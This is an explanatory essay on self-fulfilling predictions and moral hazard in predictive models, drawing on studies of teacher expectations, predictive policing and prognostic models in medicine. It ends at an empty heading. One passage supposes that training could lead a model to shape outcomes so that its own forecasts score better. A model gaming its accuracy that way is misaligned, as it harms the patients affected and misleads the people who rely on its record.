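# Moral hazard in predictive models that can influence the outcomes they forecast

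## Two ways for a prediction to come true

A predictive model uses information about a person or situation to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a patient will survive or a borrower will repay. People usually want the estimate to help them make a decision, and that decision can affect the outcome being predicted. A lender who reads that a customer is likely to default raises the interest rate, which makes default more likely. Doctors who read that an unconscious patient will almost certainly die may withdraw life support. A prediction is self-fulfilling when the way people use it brings about the predicted outcome.

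Self-fulfilling predictions improve a model's record, which creates a possible moral hazard. When a prediction can influence its own outcome, anyone who gains money, standing or a better score from the model's accuracy has a reason to let the prediction come true, or to help it along, while other people bear the consequences.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Predicting and Preferring* (2023), puts the underlying point very simply. When a model's predictions fail to match the world, there are two ways to close the gap. One is to change the model, by retraining it or altering its design, until its predictions fit. The other is to change the world until it fits the predictions. Suppose a climate model predicts more than three degrees of warming by the end of the century. Humanity could guarantee the model's success by burning as much carbon as it can. Nobody would call that progress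 in climate science, but a formula that compares predicted temperatures with measured ones would register it as an improvement all the same. (Sharadin mentions a third way, changing the scoring formula itself, and sets it aside.)

Sharadin argues that models can influence outcomes because people react to their predictions. This is his reply to the objection that models don't do anything; climate models, for example, don't emit carbon. He imagines a hedge fund whose model predicts that the share price of GameStop, a video-game retailer, will fall. The fund publicly bets on the fall. Other investors may then lose confidence and sell, driving the price down, or a crowd of small investors may take offence and buy, driving it up. Either way, the prediction has changed its own chance of being right. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction and have developed a formal theory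 of it.

### What counts as accurate

"Accuracy" covers several measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Sharadin illustrates accuracy with a weather model for which it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. More precisely, this is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

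That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to rank the cases that will have the outcome above the cases that won't. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a model that predicts death, the AUC is the probability that it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who will die than to a randomly chosen patient who will survive, with ties counting as half. For example, if the model gave risks of 90% and 40% to two patients who die, and 60% and 10% to two who survive, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. The umbrella forecaster's AUC is 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

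The Brier loss responds to both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain has a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 80% does best, on average, by saying 80%, but this is guaranteed only if the forecast doesn't change the chance of rain.

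Suppose a model gives each of ten pupils an 80% chance of passing an exam, and five pass. The average Brier loss is 0.34. The developer can reduce it to 0.25 by lowering the forecast to 50%. The second route is for the school to leave the forecast alone and get three more pupils through the exam. Eight of ten then pass, so calibration is perfect and the loss is 0.16. If all ten pass, the loss falls to 0.04. The AUC stays at 0.5 as long as some pupils pass and others fail, because every pupil has the same forecast. A single forecast for the whole group can't bring the loss below 0.25 while half of them pass. A better model could do so by identifying which five will pass, and so could anyone able to make the pupils' results more alike.

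The three extra passes are good for the pupils, and a school that helps its pupils meet an optimistic forecast is doing its job. But the loss can fall by the same amount when pupils do worse. Had the model given each pupil a 20% chance, with five passing, the loss would again be 0.34, and it would again fall to 0.16 if three pupils who were going to pass failed instead. We therefore can't tell from the score whether outcomes improved, worsened or stayed the same.

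### How a prediction produces its outcome

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, identify four conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, suppose a school buys a test of academic promise. One pupil, Ana, gets a result that predicts she will do well this year, and her teacher receives it.

First, someone has to treat the prediction as credible. The teacher may trust the result because the test has a famous name, because her colleagues rely on it, because she has nothing else to go on, or because the school's form has a space for it. King and Mertens call these the prediction's credentials, and stress that they may have little to do with evidence. She can also go along with the result despite private doubts.

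Second, a person or an automated system has to use the prediction for it to affect the outcome. The teacher might set Ana harder exercises, pass the result on to next year's teacher, or do nothing visible but come to expect more of Ana. A shopping site might predict an interest in running shoes and automatically display an advertisement for them.

Third, that use has to be able to affect what is predicted. Ana's learning depends on the work her teacher gives her, while astronomers can't change the orbit of Halley's comet by publishing predictions about it. Fourth, the predicted outcome has to occur because of that use. Ana works through the harder exercises, learns more than she otherwise would have, and gets a high mark.

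King and Mertens admit that the list is somewhat redundant. Nobody relies on a prediction without giving it some credit, and an outcome can't result from the use of a prediction unless the outcome is sensitive to that use. The full list is still useful because each condition is a point at which someone could break the chain from prediction to outcome.

Ana's high mark could also have come about differently. The teacher could have taught the same lessons, and Ana could have learned what she would have learned anyway, but the teacher, now expecting good work, could have read Ana's adequate essay charitably and given it a high mark. The prediction would again have come true, though only the measurement would have changed. King and Mertens call this interpretive sensitivity, as distinct from the substantive sensitivity of the first story, in which Ana herself changed. Predictive policing shows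 interpretive sensitivity when software marks a district as a likely hotspot, the police send extra patrols, and the patrols record more crime although residents behave as before.

Interpretive sensitivity does not fit neatly into either of Sharadin's two routes, because the error disappears although neither the model nor the pupil changes. How much room there is for it depends partly on what the model predicts. "Ana will write a good essay" leaves plenty, while "Ana will answer forty of fifty multiple-choice questions correctly" leaves almost none. It also depends on who does the marking. In *Teacher Expectations*, the psychologist Lee Jussim (2007) reserves the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for real changes in the pupil and calls changes only in how the pupil is judged "bias". He reports that teachers' expectations predict grades more strongly than they predict standardised test scores,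 most likely because teachers award the grades themselves. In medicine, a record of death leaves little to interpret, but a record of "poor recovery" leaves more, particularly if the doctor who relied on the prognosis also fills in the form.

A prediction can also be self-defeating, which means that acting on it prevents the predicted outcome. If the extra patrols drive offenders out of the district, and the crime figures come from a source other than the patrols, then the hotspot forecast has prevented the crime it predicted. Many of the most useful predictions are meant to be self-defeating. A school that learns a pupil is likely to fail and finds her a tutor wants the forecast to be wrong, but a simple accuracy score counts her pass as an error. That error is at least visible. Flaws in a self-fulfilling prediction are harder to notice, because people have little reason to investigate a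 forecast that came true.

### The pupil who would have succeeded anyway

The fourth condition has a problem. Ana did well after her teacher set the harder exercises, but she might have done well anyway.

King and Mertens distinguish three possibilities. In the first, Ana would not have succeeded without the prediction and the teacher's response to it. They call this prediction transformative. In the second, the harder exercises made her succeed, but if the teacher had never set them, she would have found another source of motivation and succeeded anyway. They call this prediction operative, and it still counts as self-fulfilling, just as a careless bonfire still causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started a similar one. In the third, Ana's essay is so good that any reader would give it top marks. Her teacher was disposed to mark generously but didn't need to. The prediction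 guaranteed the outcome without producing it, so King and Mertens call it self-securing and don't count it as self-fulfilling.

In all three cases, the records show a prediction of success followed by a success. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what would have happened without the prediction, which nobody can observe for a single pupil. King and Mertens suggest that responsibility may be lighter in the operative case, since the outcome was coming anyway. That seems right as far as it goes, but it also makes "it would have happened anyway" a convenient excuse that is hard to check.

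The older definition excludes most of these cases because it requires the process to begin with a false belief, which then leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. It comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, the Last National Bank is sound in 1932 until its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. The people who spread the rumour can then point to the ruin as proof that they were right, so the prophecy, in Merton's phrase, "perpetuates a reign of error". Merton applied the idea mainly to race. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many Black workers with little besides strikebreaking to live on. In industries where the unions later admitted them, Black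 strikebreaking virtually disappeared.

(The bank may not have been the best choice of parable. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviews the historical studies and finds good evidence that runs forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but very little that they often caused sound banks to fail. During the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed already differed from those that survived.)

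Merton's definition requires a self-fulfilling prediction to be false at first, so a prediction that Ana will succeed doesn't count if she was going to succeed anyway. King and Mertens drop this requirement. They also drop Merton's emphasis on public definitions of a situation, since a prediction can affect the outcome even if only one teacher believes it. Falsity is also an awkward test for modern models, because a forecast of 80% isn't plainly true or false about one pupil, even after the outcome is known.

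Biggs finds falsity troublesome for a different reason, which is that sometimes there is no prior fact for the belief to be false about. If police charge an unruly crowd because they think it is violent, and the crowd fights back, there may be no fact about whether it was peaceful beforehand. He proposes asking instead what would have happened if the police had believed something else and held back. This is a good test, but it differs slightly from the one King and Mertens use. They compare the actual course of events with one in which nobody made or used the prediction, while Biggs compares it with one in which somebody held a different belief. The two comparisons can give different answers for Ana. With no prediction, she might have found her own motivation and succeeded, while a prediction of failure, followed by a year of dull exercises, might have made her fail. Anyone who claims that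 a pupil or a patient would have ended up in the same place regardless should say which comparison they mean.

Biggs counts a process as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if at least some of those involved misunderstand it, thinking the belief reflected reality when it created that reality. King and Mertens also allow cases in which everyone understands the process, such as when doctors withdraw life support after a poor prognosis, knowing that death will follow. The wider definition is better for questions about incentives, because a definition that required everyone to be confused would exclude anyone who understood the process and profited from it.

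### How large the effect is in schools

Ana is invented, but her case is based on a famous experiment, reported in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school they called Oak School that the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition" had identified certain children who were about to make rapid intellectual gains. No such test existed, and the researchers had picked about a fifth of the children at random. After a year, the 65 named children had gained 12.2 IQ points on average, and the 255 others had gained 8.4.

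Because the names were chosen at random, the teachers' expectations could not have been accurate in advance, so any real difference between the groups has to come from the second route. The results are less convincing. Nearly all of the difference came from the youngest children. The named first-graders gained 15.4 points more than their classmates and the named second-graders 9.5 more, but those two grades had only 19 named children in total. In the third, fifth and sixth grades, the named children gained no more than their classmates, or slightly less. Claiborn (1969) objected that there was no significant gain in grades three to six. Jussim points to five named children with scarcely believable scores, including one who went from 17 to 110 and another who went from 133 to 202. Without those five, the difference between the groups disappears. Rosenthal and Jacobson themselves report a repeat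 of the experiment in two middle-class Midwestern schools, where the named children had no advantage in total IQ. On the reasoning part of the test, the girls' result was reversed there, with the named girls gaining about five points and the other girls about fifteen.

According to Jussim, about a third of later attempts to reproduce the effect succeeded. Critics considered this a failure, but defenders made the stronger argument that chance alone would have produced a success rate of about 5%. A 1978 synthesis of 345 studies of expectations, which Jussim regards as conclusive, found an overall correlation of about .30. Researchers still disagree about how large the effects are, but there is now little dispute that they exist.

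*Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005) reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that the self-fulfilling effects of teacher expectations are typically small and may fade over time rather than build up. Jussim puts them at 0.1 to 0.2 in ordinary classrooms, where teachers form their own expectations and no researcher misleads them. *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2024) reaches a very different conclusion, citing an average effect of 0.58 across nine meta-analyses.

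Part of this is a difference of units. Jussim's figures are standardised regression coefficients, which behave roughly like correlations, while the 0.58 is a difference between group averages, measured in standard deviations. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of .1 to .2 corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. That range includes the Oak School result, which Rubie-Davies and Hattie put at 0.35, and the 0.32 that Biggs cites for experiments under the most favourable conditions, with researchers planting the expectation at the start of the school year. At 0.32, about 63% of the favoured pupils score above the other group's median. The estimates therefore differ less than the words "small" and "powerful" suggest, though 0.58 is still well above the rest.

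Rubie-Davies and Hattie also report differences of 0.85 to 0.92 between types of teacher, for instance between teachers who expect every pupil to make large gains and teachers who expect little from the whole class. They note that the high-expectation teachers also explain concepts more carefully, ask better questions and manage their classrooms better, so these differences don't measure the effect of expectations alone.

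Jussim estimates how much each of Sharadin's two routes contributes in ordinary classrooms. He attributes between two thirds and three quarters of the agreement between teachers' expectations and pupils' later achievement to the teachers being right about the pupils, and the remaining quarter to a third to the unintended influence of the expectations themselves. That influence can be much larger for some groups than the average suggests. In data from Michigan schools that Biggs describes, the effect for African American pupils was 1.35 standard deviations, enough to separate a C from a B+. These proportions do not carry over to medicine, because a decision to end treatment does not compete with other influences the way a teacher's expectation does over a school year.

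### Two senses of moral hazard

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance, where underwriters used it for the danger that a policyholder with good fire cover would grow careless about fire or set one deliberately. Economists adopted the term when they wrote about health insurance. Kenneth Arrow observed in a 1963 article on uncertainty and medical care that the cost of an illness depends partly on the choice of doctor and on how much care the patient is willing to use, and that insurance affects both. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that this behavior need not be immoral. If a consultation costs 100 dollars and a patient values it at 30 but pays nothing, the patient sensibly goes. The other 70 dollars are wasted, and everyone who pays premiums shares the cost.

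Bengt Holmström gave the idea its standard mathematical form in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). An employer, the principal, hires a worker, the agent, and can see the result of the work, which depends partly on luck, but not the work itself. A flat wage gives the agent no reason to make an effort, while pay that depends on the result gives the agent a reason but adds the risk of losing pay through bad luck. The best contract balances the incentive against the risk, and Holmström showed that the employer can improve on it with any further signal that carries information about what the agent did.

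In this strict sense, moral hazard requires an action that the principal can't see, a benefit to the person who takes it, and harm to someone else. Rewarding accuracy fits this pattern. A hospital that rewards accurate prognosis can't tell from the accuracy score whether the prognosis improved or the prediction influenced what happened to the patients afterwards.

In ethics and ordinary speech, people use "moral hazard" more loosely, for any standing temptation to do wrong. Sharadin uses it this way. He imagines a doctor whose in-house model has predicted that a patient would prefer radiation to surgery. When the patient says he prefers surgery, the doctor offers him gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps, because the patient's answer is lowering the model's accuracy. As a remedy, Sharadin proposes separating clinicians' incentive to improve the model's accuracy from any incentive to shape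 what patients want. The patient sees what the doctor is doing and asks for a referral, but the hospital may not see it if it reads only the accuracy report. The same conduct can therefore be a moral hazard in the loose sense between doctor and patient, and in the strict sense between doctor and hospital.

King and Mertens reach the economists' requirement of hidden action on philosophical grounds. They argue that a group can't deliberately make a prediction come true if every member knows what they are doing, because the prediction is then a shared plan. A deliberately self-fulfilling prediction needs someone who still takes it for an ordinary forecast.

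### Who could make a prediction true

Four parties could do it in a hospital: the model, its developer, the clinician and the institution.

Unlike other forecasters, a model can only output a prediction, and people must act on it for it to have any effect. Sharadin accepts the term "performative prediction" reluctantly for this reason, since it can suggest that the model itself does something. A model also can't gain money or reputation or suffer losses, so moral hazard in the strict sense doesn't apply to it. It can be said to have an incentive to produce a certain prediction if doing so would raise its score, but this doesn't settle whether training would ever lead it to do so. That could happen without anyone intending it. Biggs describes a group of homeopaths who all dispense equally useless remedies. Those who believe most fervently in their remedies raise their patients' hopes the most,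 get the strongest placebo response, and keep their patients, while their more cautious colleagues go out of business. Competition selects for self-fulfilling belief without any deceit, much as training a model keeps whatever scores well.

The developer of a prognostic tool has an ordinary interest in its published accuracy, which is part of what sells it. The developer also chooses which outcome the tool predicts, how the screen presents the figure, and which patients count in the evaluation. A bold red "95% risk of death" can prompt a different response than the same number in a table. But the developer is rarely present when anyone acts on the prediction, and can truthfully say that the company only makes forecasts.

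Of the four, the clinician has the most direct power over a particular patient, through the treatments she offers or stops and the way she describes the options. She may also record the outcome, in which case she can make a prediction come true through how she interprets the outcome as well as by influencing the outcome itself. It is less obvious what she gains from a model's accuracy, unless her pay or reputation depends on it or she made the forecast herself.

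The institution decides what the others can see and what they earn. It buys the model, sets the threshold at which a prediction triggers action, allocates the beds and chooses the figures by which it judges its staff. It can also turn a prediction into a rule, such as a protocol that withholds intensive care from everyone above a certain predicted risk. A doctor who gives up too early on one patient affects one outcome, but the protocol affects the whole group, and every death in that group is then recorded as a correct prediction.

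## How this differs from an ordinary forecasting error

Most forecasting errors come to light when someone compares the forecasts with the outcomes. This is true of a model that overstates everyone's risk, works well for men but badly for women, or loses accuracy when a hospital starts to admit a different kind of patient. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives an example from the first wave of COVID-19, when changes in patients and their care altered the pattern of sepsis alerts at hospitals, and one hospital temporarily turned its alerts off.

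Comparing a forecast with its outcome fails to reveal a mistake when the forecast helped produce that outcome, because the two then agree even if the forecast was worthless when it was made. King and Mertens call such mistakes "errors without error signals" and illustrate them with a story about police captains.

### The police captains

A city hires data scientists to predict each day which areas will have the most crime. An unnoticed bug in a software update then makes the predicted hotspots essentially random. Three precinct captains use the predictions for a month. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the hotspots. Captain Rotation keeps the number of officers in each area the same but rotates who goes where, so that everyone takes a turn at the hard work. Captain Avoidance sends her officers away from the hotspots to reduce their stress.

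Suppose 40 offences a month take place in every area, and officers record 10 of them with normal patrols, 20 with extra patrols and 2 with almost no patrols. Captain Deployment finds 20 recorded offences in a typical hotspot and 10 elsewhere, and concludes that the software works. Captain Rotation finds 10 in both, and Captain Avoidance finds 2 in a typical hotspot and 10 elsewhere. King and Mertens think Rotation and Avoidance are better placed than Deployment, because the mismatch between the predictions and the recorded offences gives them a reason to question the software.

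Captain Avoidance can't tell whether the software works either. Suppose it had worked, and its hotspots really had 80 offences each. Her officers would have recorded 4 there and 10 elsewhere, and she would still have concluded that the software was useless. Captain Deployment would have found 40 against 10 and still concluded that it worked. The gap is wider than with random hotspots, but its size is no use to her unless she knows how many of the recorded offences are due to the extra patrols. Only Captain Rotation would have reached a different conclusion, because she would have found 20 offences in the hotspots instead of 10. She can test the software because the way she uses its predictions doesn't affect how much crime her officers record.

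Captain Deployment's underlying mistake is to treat the crime figures as independent of where she sends her officers. King and Mertens call this a process mistake and accept that she could have worked it out herself. This is much harder in more complicated settings. People often turn to predictive models because they don't understand what drives an outcome, and machine learning can find useful patterns without explaining them. The model's track record may then be the only evidence of its quality. Checking the record more carefully doesn't help, because a self-fulfilling prediction passes every such check. Often, too, one team makes the predictions and another acts on them, so the people who see the accuracy figures may not know how anyone used the forecasts.

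A good record also encourages people to rely on the predictions more. If Captain Deployment sends even more officers to the next month's hotspots, the record will look even better, although the hotspots are still random. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. They distinguish it from an outcome feedback loop, in which the data scientists also train the software on the distorted crime figures, so the predictions themselves change. A credibility loop can strengthen any reason people first had for trusting a prediction, including a prejudice about the people who live in the area.

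### A model that improves by doing harm

The captains' predictions mainly changed what officers wrote down. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's record can also improve because more patients die.

In one example, a medical centre decides to reserve radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients it expects to live longest, because the treatment has side effects. Researchers build an outcome prediction model that uses the tumour's growth rate to estimate a patient's chance of surviving six months. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them get worse predictions and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who were benefiting from it.

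Suppose a model forecasts survival for 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When doctors give everyone radiotherapy, the model correctly forecasts that 80% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group will survive. Based on these forecasts, the doctors then withhold radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, and survival in that group falls to 10%. Overall survival falls from 60% to 45%.

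The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who die, rises from 0.71 to 0.85, even though the model is unchanged and 30 more patients have died. Before the change there were 120 survivors and 80 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranked 4,800 pairs correctly and tied on 4,000, which count as half, so the AUC was 6,800 out of 9,600, or 0.71. After the change there are 90 survivors and 110 deaths, which makes 9,900 pairs. The model ranks 7,200 of them correctly and ties on 2,500, so the AUC is 8,450 out of 9,900, or 0.85.

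Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens. They assume that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, that they now treat only patients whose predicted outcome is above a threshold, and that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This is a narrower, statistical use of the term, about how the model ranks patients rather than whether a particular prediction caused a particular death. When the predicted outcome is a good one, such as survival, a model is always self-fulfilling in this sense if the treatment doesn't reduce any group's chances. The model is harmful if it leads doctors to stop a treatment that was helping a group or start one that makes a group worse off. A model that leads doctors to stop giving an effective treatment to patients with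 a poor prognosis is therefore both self-fulfilling and harmful.

The same result can occur even if the model was poor to begin with. Suppose it had the two groups the wrong way round, so that doctors withheld radiotherapy from the slow-growing group, whose survival fell from 80% to 30%. The AUC would rise from 0.29, much worse than chance, to 0.55, slightly better than chance. As with Captain Deployment's random hotspots, the model would look better because people had acted on it.

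In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. This happened even when they considered only treatments that help patients on average, as approved treatments usually do. As in the example, doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome. That may well be right if the treatment is futile for those patients, but a high AUC can't show that it is futile.

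### What calibration can and can't reveal

In the radiotherapy example, the model does become miscalibrated. It forecast 40% survival for the fast-growing group, but 10% survived. Someone who checked would notice the gap, but could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was too optimistic about these patients, which would make doctors even less willing to treat them.

The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model forecasts 10% survival for the fast-growing group, doctors continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 10% survive. The forecast is now correct for patients who don't get the treatment, and the records include no recent patients who did. The hospital believes it has fixed the problem, but checking calibration no longer reveals the harm.

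Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated on the data from before its deployment and remains well calibrated afterwards, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. If a forecast of 40% survival for a group is correct both before and after deployment, the group's survival rate hasn't changed. Either doctors haven't changed the group's treatment, or the change had no effect on survival. The retrained radiotherapy model isn't an exception, because its 10% forecast would have been badly wrong for the patients in the original data.

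A hospital that wants a model to improve survival should therefore expect its original forecasts to become wrong. (The proof covers the simple case in which each group has its own forecast. If many different patients share a forecast of 40%, a change in treatment could save some and kill as many others, and the model would stay calibrated.)

The table adds a case in which the doctors respond to the poor forecast by giving the fast-growing group a stronger treatment, and 70% of the group survive. A lower Brier loss is better.

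| What doctors do | Survival, fast-growing group | Survival, all patients | AUC | Brier loss | Forecast for fast-growing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone as before | 40% | 60% | 0.71 | 0.20 | 40%, correct |
| Withhold treatment from the fast-growing group | 10% | 45% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 40%, too high |
| Continue to withhold it after retraining | 10% | 45% | 0.85 | 0.125 | 10%, correct |
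| Give the fast-growing group a stronger treatment | 70% | 75% | 0.57 | 0.23 | 40%, too low |

The Brier loss depends partly on calibration, but it improves even before the retraining, when the model overestimates the fast-growing group's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. So many of the group now die that a low survival forecast is usually close to the outcome. Both overall scores are best when survival is lowest and worst when it is highest.

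A rising AUC can also accompany a benefit to patients. If no one had received radiotherapy before, and the centre introduced it only for patients with a good prognosis, the AUC would rise because those patients lived longer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, one can distinguish harmful from beneficial cases by knowing whether the predicted outcome is desirable, whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and whether the AUC rose or fell. They offer this as a way to investigate a model that a hospital has already deployed without proper testing, not as a substitute for testing.

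They also looked at guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency, which calls for monitoring medical software once it is in use but mostly concerns the model's predictive performance. A hospital following this guidance could keep the model that leads doctors to withhold radiotherapy and withdraw the one that leads them to treat patients better.

### Models that look worse because they helped

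*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated what happens to a model's performance when doctors act on its warnings and save some of the patients. The simulation used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston.

An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), describes in detail how the researchers tested retraining. They divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, and applied it to the next. For a set share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, they changed the record from "died" to "survived", as if the warning had led doctors to save them. To allow for some neglect, they also recorded harm for 1% of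 the patients whom the model had correctly judged to be safe. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

Even when warnings saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, its AUC after one retraining was 0.74, compared with 0.82 if no one had acted on the warnings. The researchers adjusted each model to catch 90% of deaths. At that setting, 73 of every 100 patients who survived set off a false alarm, instead of 56. Specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly identifies, was therefore 0.27 instead of 0.44, a relative loss of 39%. This is the largest loss in the published paper, which reports relative losses of 9% to 39%. Performance roughly stabilised after two or three rounds of retraining.

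The model gets worse because the altered records contain patients who looked as if they would die and didn't. The model can't account for the interventions that saved them, so it learns to underestimate the danger of their symptoms. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk. The retrained model may therefore be worse for later patients, even though the poor score reflects the fact that doctors saved earlier ones.

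A successful model can also spoil the data for other models. In the second part of the study, a hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and researchers later develop a model that predicts death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the mortality model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury, so preventing the injury would often have prevented the death. The mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would have been if no one had used the kidney model. In the third part, a hospital uses both models at once, and acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition and makes the other model's prediction out of date. When doctors acted on 75% of correct warnings, the accuracy of the mortality model fell from 0.49 to 0.35.

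Vaid and colleagues tried telling the model which patients' treatment had already changed because of a prediction, and they also tried removing those patients from the training data. Neither remedy fully restored performance, and both require hospitals to record when doctors act on a prediction, which the researchers urge them to start doing. The University of Michigan news release *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes such models as "victims of their own success". In it, Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior researchers, warns against concluding that predictive models are unreliable and says they need regular maintenance.

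The study is a simulation in which the researchers chose how often the warnings would work, so it can't show that real models save 5% of these patients, or any at all. It does show that we should expect a model's accuracy to fall if its warnings save patients. A hospital whose model has lost accuracy still has to find out whether the model is getting worse or its warnings are preventing deaths.

### Detecting the harm

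In the radiotherapy example, the easiest warning sign to spot is that the share of patients with fast-growing tumours who receive radiotherapy drops from 100% to zero, which hospitals can see without any statistics. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor changes in treatment and patients' outcomes as well as accuracy. But comparing survival before and after a model's introduction can mislead, because other things change at the same time. For example, a new drug could raise survival by 15 points and completely hide the damage.

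#### Randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids this problem because it measures how patients fare rather than whether the predictions come true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour giving the model to some caregivers, chosen at random, and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. If survival is 60% without the model and 45% with it, a trial that randomises individual patients would need about 175 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomising caregivers requires more patients, because patients of the same caregiver tend to have similar outcomes.

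Trials can also show that a prediction has little effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Researchers randomised whether judges saw the score, then followed the defendants for two years. Seeing it made judges more lenient towards women but made a negligible difference to their decisions overall, so the score could do little to make its own predictions come true.

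Trials are slow and expensive, but developers update models often. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) reports that hospitals implement most models based on accuracy alone. It explores a cheaper method for cases where doctors treat every patient above a certain risk score and no one below it. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly identical, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the treatment. This comparison gives little information about patients far from the threshold. It wouldn't work in the radiotherapy example, where every forecast is either 80% or 40% and no patient is near the threshold. The standard version also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which is doubtful if the model keeps learning from its own patients, because each treatment then influences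 the scores of later patients.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reuse an old trial to evaluate a new version of a model. The method takes what the new model would have predicted for each patient in the old trial and calculates the best and worst average outcomes those predictions could have led to. It assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that a prediction doesn't influence whether it is correct. The second assumption is reasonable for diagnosis. If a model reads an X-ray and predicts pneumonia, its prediction may affect whether the patient survives, but not whether she had pneumonia when the X-ray was taken. Neither assumption is safe for a forecast of death, so the method can't be used for the models that most need testing.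 If a forecast leads doctors to give up on a patient who would have lived, it turns out to be correct, and the method would count it as harmless.

Researchers can also randomise the predictions themselves. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes doing this before anyone trains a model. A coin toss decides whether each person gets a prediction of "yes" or "no", and the researchers compare what happens to the two groups. The coin toss is essential because, with real predictions from an accurate model, more of the people predicted to die would die than of those predicted to live, even if the predictions had no effect.

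Gower-Winter and Krempl also give a formula for how many people the test needs. If a good prediction leads to 40% survival and a bad one to 10%, the formula gives 16 people per group. At that size the test would detect the effect only about half the time, and an 80% chance would require roughly twice as many people. If the survival rates are 40% and 38%, the formula gives about 4,600 per group. With only 1,000 available, the effect falls into what they call a region of indistinguishability, where it may exist but the test can't reliably detect it.

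The more serious limit is ethical. At these survival rates, withholding an effective treatment from 16 patients because of a coin toss would lead to about five more deaths. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such tests can be unethical in healthcare. The method is better suited to cases like online recommendations, where a random prediction does little harm. Its simplest version also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way, so it could miss a prediction that helped some people and harmed as many others.

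#### Patients treated without the prediction

A hospital can keep a permanent comparison group whose care doesn't depend on the model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this as a way to retrain a model on data that its own predictions haven't affected. In the radiotherapy example, the holdout group would still receive treatment, and about 40% of its patients with fast-growing tumours would survive. The hospital would then see that the original forecast had been right and that withholding treatment had caused the deaths. Like Captain Rotation's figures, the holdout group's results are informative because the predictions don't affect them.

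The holdout group has to be large enough to produce a good updated model, but everyone in it goes without whatever benefit the model brings. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give methods for choosing the best size and apply them to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Denying patients the use of an accurate model can leave them better off, as in the radiotherapy example, and nobody knows which group is better off until someone compares them. A practical problem is that doctors who use the model for most of their patients may learn what it tends to predict and apply that to the holdout group too.

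*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses the difficulty of using holdout sets with models that predict death or hospital readmission, and reviews methods that use data hospitals already have. One method includes the model's earlier prediction as an input when forecasting the outcome, to learn how people react to predictions. This works only if the data let researchers separate the effect of the prediction from that of the patient's condition. The data in the radiotherapy example don't allow this, because every patient with a fast-growing tumour got the low forecast and nobody else did.

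#### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

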